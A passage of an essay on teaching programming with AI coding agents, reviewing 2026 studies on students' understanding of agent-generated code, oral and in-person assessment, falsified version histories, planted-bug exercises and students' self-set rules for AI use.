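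The most important result for teachers may be that the first programs students built with the agent didn't show which students were stronger. Students who had done better on a background quiz built better programs with the chatbot, but quiz scores didn't predict program quality with the agent. They did still predict how well students understood the program. *Beyond the Prompt: Linking What Developers Ask, Do, and Understand with Coding Agents* (2026) found a similar mismatch between program quality and understanding in two of ten experienced developers. One wrote a program that passed 112 of 136 tests but couldn't explain it, while the other's program passed only 31 tests but the developer explained it well.

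In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) studied a course in which 18 pairs of students, most of them close to graduating, had a week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines using agents. Students had to write a specification for each part before generating its code. In a survey that 33 of the 36 students answered, the median student reported reading 30% of the generated code before saving it to the project. More than half (58%) disagreed that they could explain any part of it to a colleague, which probably means there were some parts they could not explain. And 55% said they could not modify it without the agent.

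These are self-reports, and nobody tested the students or compared them with a class that had no agents. The assignment also made careful checking almost impossible. The median project had 11,115 lines and the median student spent eight hours on the assignment, so a student who spent all that time reading code would have had to read about 23 lines a minute.

Still, the results raise problems for the flaky-compiler argument. Agents wrote at least 69% of the specifications, and students marked only three of the 277 as handwritten. Moving the thinking from code to specifications won't help if students have agents write the specifications too. Taking responsibility was also difficult. Seventeen students said they felt responsible for the program's defects, but six of them could not have modified the code without the agent.

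Students may check more when the agent makes visible mistakes. In a spring 2026 course at Brown University, about 20 students who had already taken computer science asked agents to build an upside-down version of Tetris, in which the pieces rise from the bottom. One student said the program "kind of worked" but was full of small errors. The teachers also held code reviews, in which students had to explain and defend their decisions. Tasks that expose agents' mistakes may not stay useful for long. A facilitator at the workshop that Akbar and colleagues describe thought an assignment might resist AI for perhaps a semester.

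### Catching shallow work and preventing it

Since a working program no longer shows what a student knows, teachers have been changing how they assess students. Some changes mainly catch students who complete work without understanding it, and others try to make this less common:

| Change | What it can catch | How it might prevent shallow work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised exam | Students who can't work without AI | Gives them a reason to practise | Less weight on homework and long projects |
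| Conversation about submitted work | Students who can't explain their program | Sends them back to study it | Staff time |
| Record of prompts and versions | Work that appeared suddenly | May deter blatant copying | Time spent checking; students can forge records |
| Stages with and without AI | Little, unless the stage without AI is supervised | Reserves time for practice | Class time |
| Planted errors in AI code | Students who can't repair code, if supervised | Gives practice in checking | Time to prepare exercises |
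| Personal rules for AI use | Nothing | Gets students to decide in advance when to ask | Relies on willpower |

An exam can reveal the problem too late to help. At NTNU, the programming students who automatically turned to AI got lower grades on exams taken without it, so the prospect of those exams evidently hadn't stopped them from relying on it. Giving exams more weight might change that, but MIT's committee warns that it would also reduce students' incentive to put effort into problem sets and projects. Students get most of their practice from that work. A short exam also can't test whether someone can work carefully on a large program for weeks.

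Kästner (2026), in *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework*, describes a compromise in a course on building software around machine-learning models, usually with 100 to 170 students. Students may use AI for everything except the written and oral exams. After every assignment, each student has a 15-minute conversation with a teaching assistant, worth 20% of the assignment's points. These conversations replace written reflections, which AI could produce. Quite a few students fail on the first attempt, but they can try again without losing points.

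Retries can help prevent gaps in understanding as well as detect them. A student who can't explain her design has to go back and study it while the course is still running, whereas a student who fails a final exam may never return to the subject. But Kästner reports no comparison of what students learned before and after the change. He mentions that a Stanford course is apparently evaluating a similar approach in a controlled experiment.

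One round of conversations with 150 students takes 37.5 hours, not counting retries. Kästner's course has about 20 students per teaching assistant, so each assistant would spend around five hours per round. The 700-student course would need 175 hours per assignment. MIT's committee also recommends oral exams and in-class conversations, but accepts that they would require more teaching assistants and class time, and perhaps limits on class size.

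Oral assessment can also misjudge students. Akbar and colleagues note that a student may fail to explain a system because of weak understanding, weak communication skills or both. Some teachers had seen students who had done the work break down when asked what would happen if part of a program were different. Kästner acknowledges that the conversations are harder for anxious students, but points out that written exams are too.

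Kästner has also added a 10% penalty for resubmitting assignments. Students could previously correct and resubmit a limited number without penalty to regain lost points, but some began submitting AI-generated work without thinking and then fixing only what the marker flagged. He says AI has pushed him away from the frequent, low-stakes work with feedback that research on learning supports. He still keeps much of it because it helps students who want to learn, even though some will get through without learning deeply.

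Explanations that students prepare at home are a much weaker safeguard. In the 700-student course, students submitted a written explanation of their project and a short video. AI had written many of the video scripts, though the teacher thought most students had put real thought into them. Failure rates on in-person tests still rose, and she concluded that students had "deluded themselves into thinking they were learning". Other things may have changed between classes, but the project marks had evidently not revealed the problem. Marking also took her an enormous amount of time, mostly because she had to work out how to coach her teaching assistants through an unfamiliar rubric.

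Records of how students worked can help catch shallow work. MIT's committee suggests having students submit a version history, which might show that an assignment appeared within minutes. But Pinto and colleagues found that one team had falsified its project's history by asking an agent for backdated specifications and rewriting the history to include them. The team got caught because GitHub, which stored the code, kept its own activity log. All three teams that reached 100,000 lines had also padded their projects with generated code that the application never used. One application had only 742 lines of real code among 137,733.

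If teachers plant errors in AI code, students can practice checking it without waiting for the model to make a mistake. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes an exercise in a first course on C at the University of Auckland, in which students read and repaired code from an assistant that sometimes added bugs. Of the 917 students who took part, 897 solved at least two of the five problems, which was enough for full credit. Their teachers had warned them to expect mistakes, though, so the result doesn't show that they would look for errors on their own.

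### Students' own rules for using AI

Instead of restricting AI, teachers can ask students to decide how they want to use it. Padiyath, Shen and Ericson (2026), in *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI*, tried this with 217 students in an intermediate Python course. In week 2, students wrote down what they wanted to learn and set themselves rules, such as asking AI only after working on a problem alone for 30 minutes. They reviewed the rules after each of two supervised midterm exams. Nobody enforced the rules, and students earned 1.5% of their final grade for completing the reflections.

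This is close to a direct exercise in metacognition. Of the 185 students who completed the last reflection, 58% said the contract had changed how they thought about using AI. It seemed to help mainly students who had not already settled on an approach.

Changing how students think about AI is easier than changing what they do. About 13% said they forgot about the contract between reviews, and 11% said they abandoned their rules under pressure. Both figures could be too low because they count only students who mentioned these problems and exclude the 32 who never completed the last reflection. The study had no comparison group and did not examine whether the contracts affected exam scores. Padiyath and colleagues cite a controlled study by Zilin Wang and colleagues in which combining ChatGPT with support for self-regulation improved students' motivation and confidence but did not significantly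 improve learning.

Contracts take little staff time, but students must repeatedly resist an easy answer on their own, often late at night before a deadline. Students suggested weekly reminders. Padiyath and colleagues also propose spacing out assignments so that fewer students rush, which would make the rules easier to keep.
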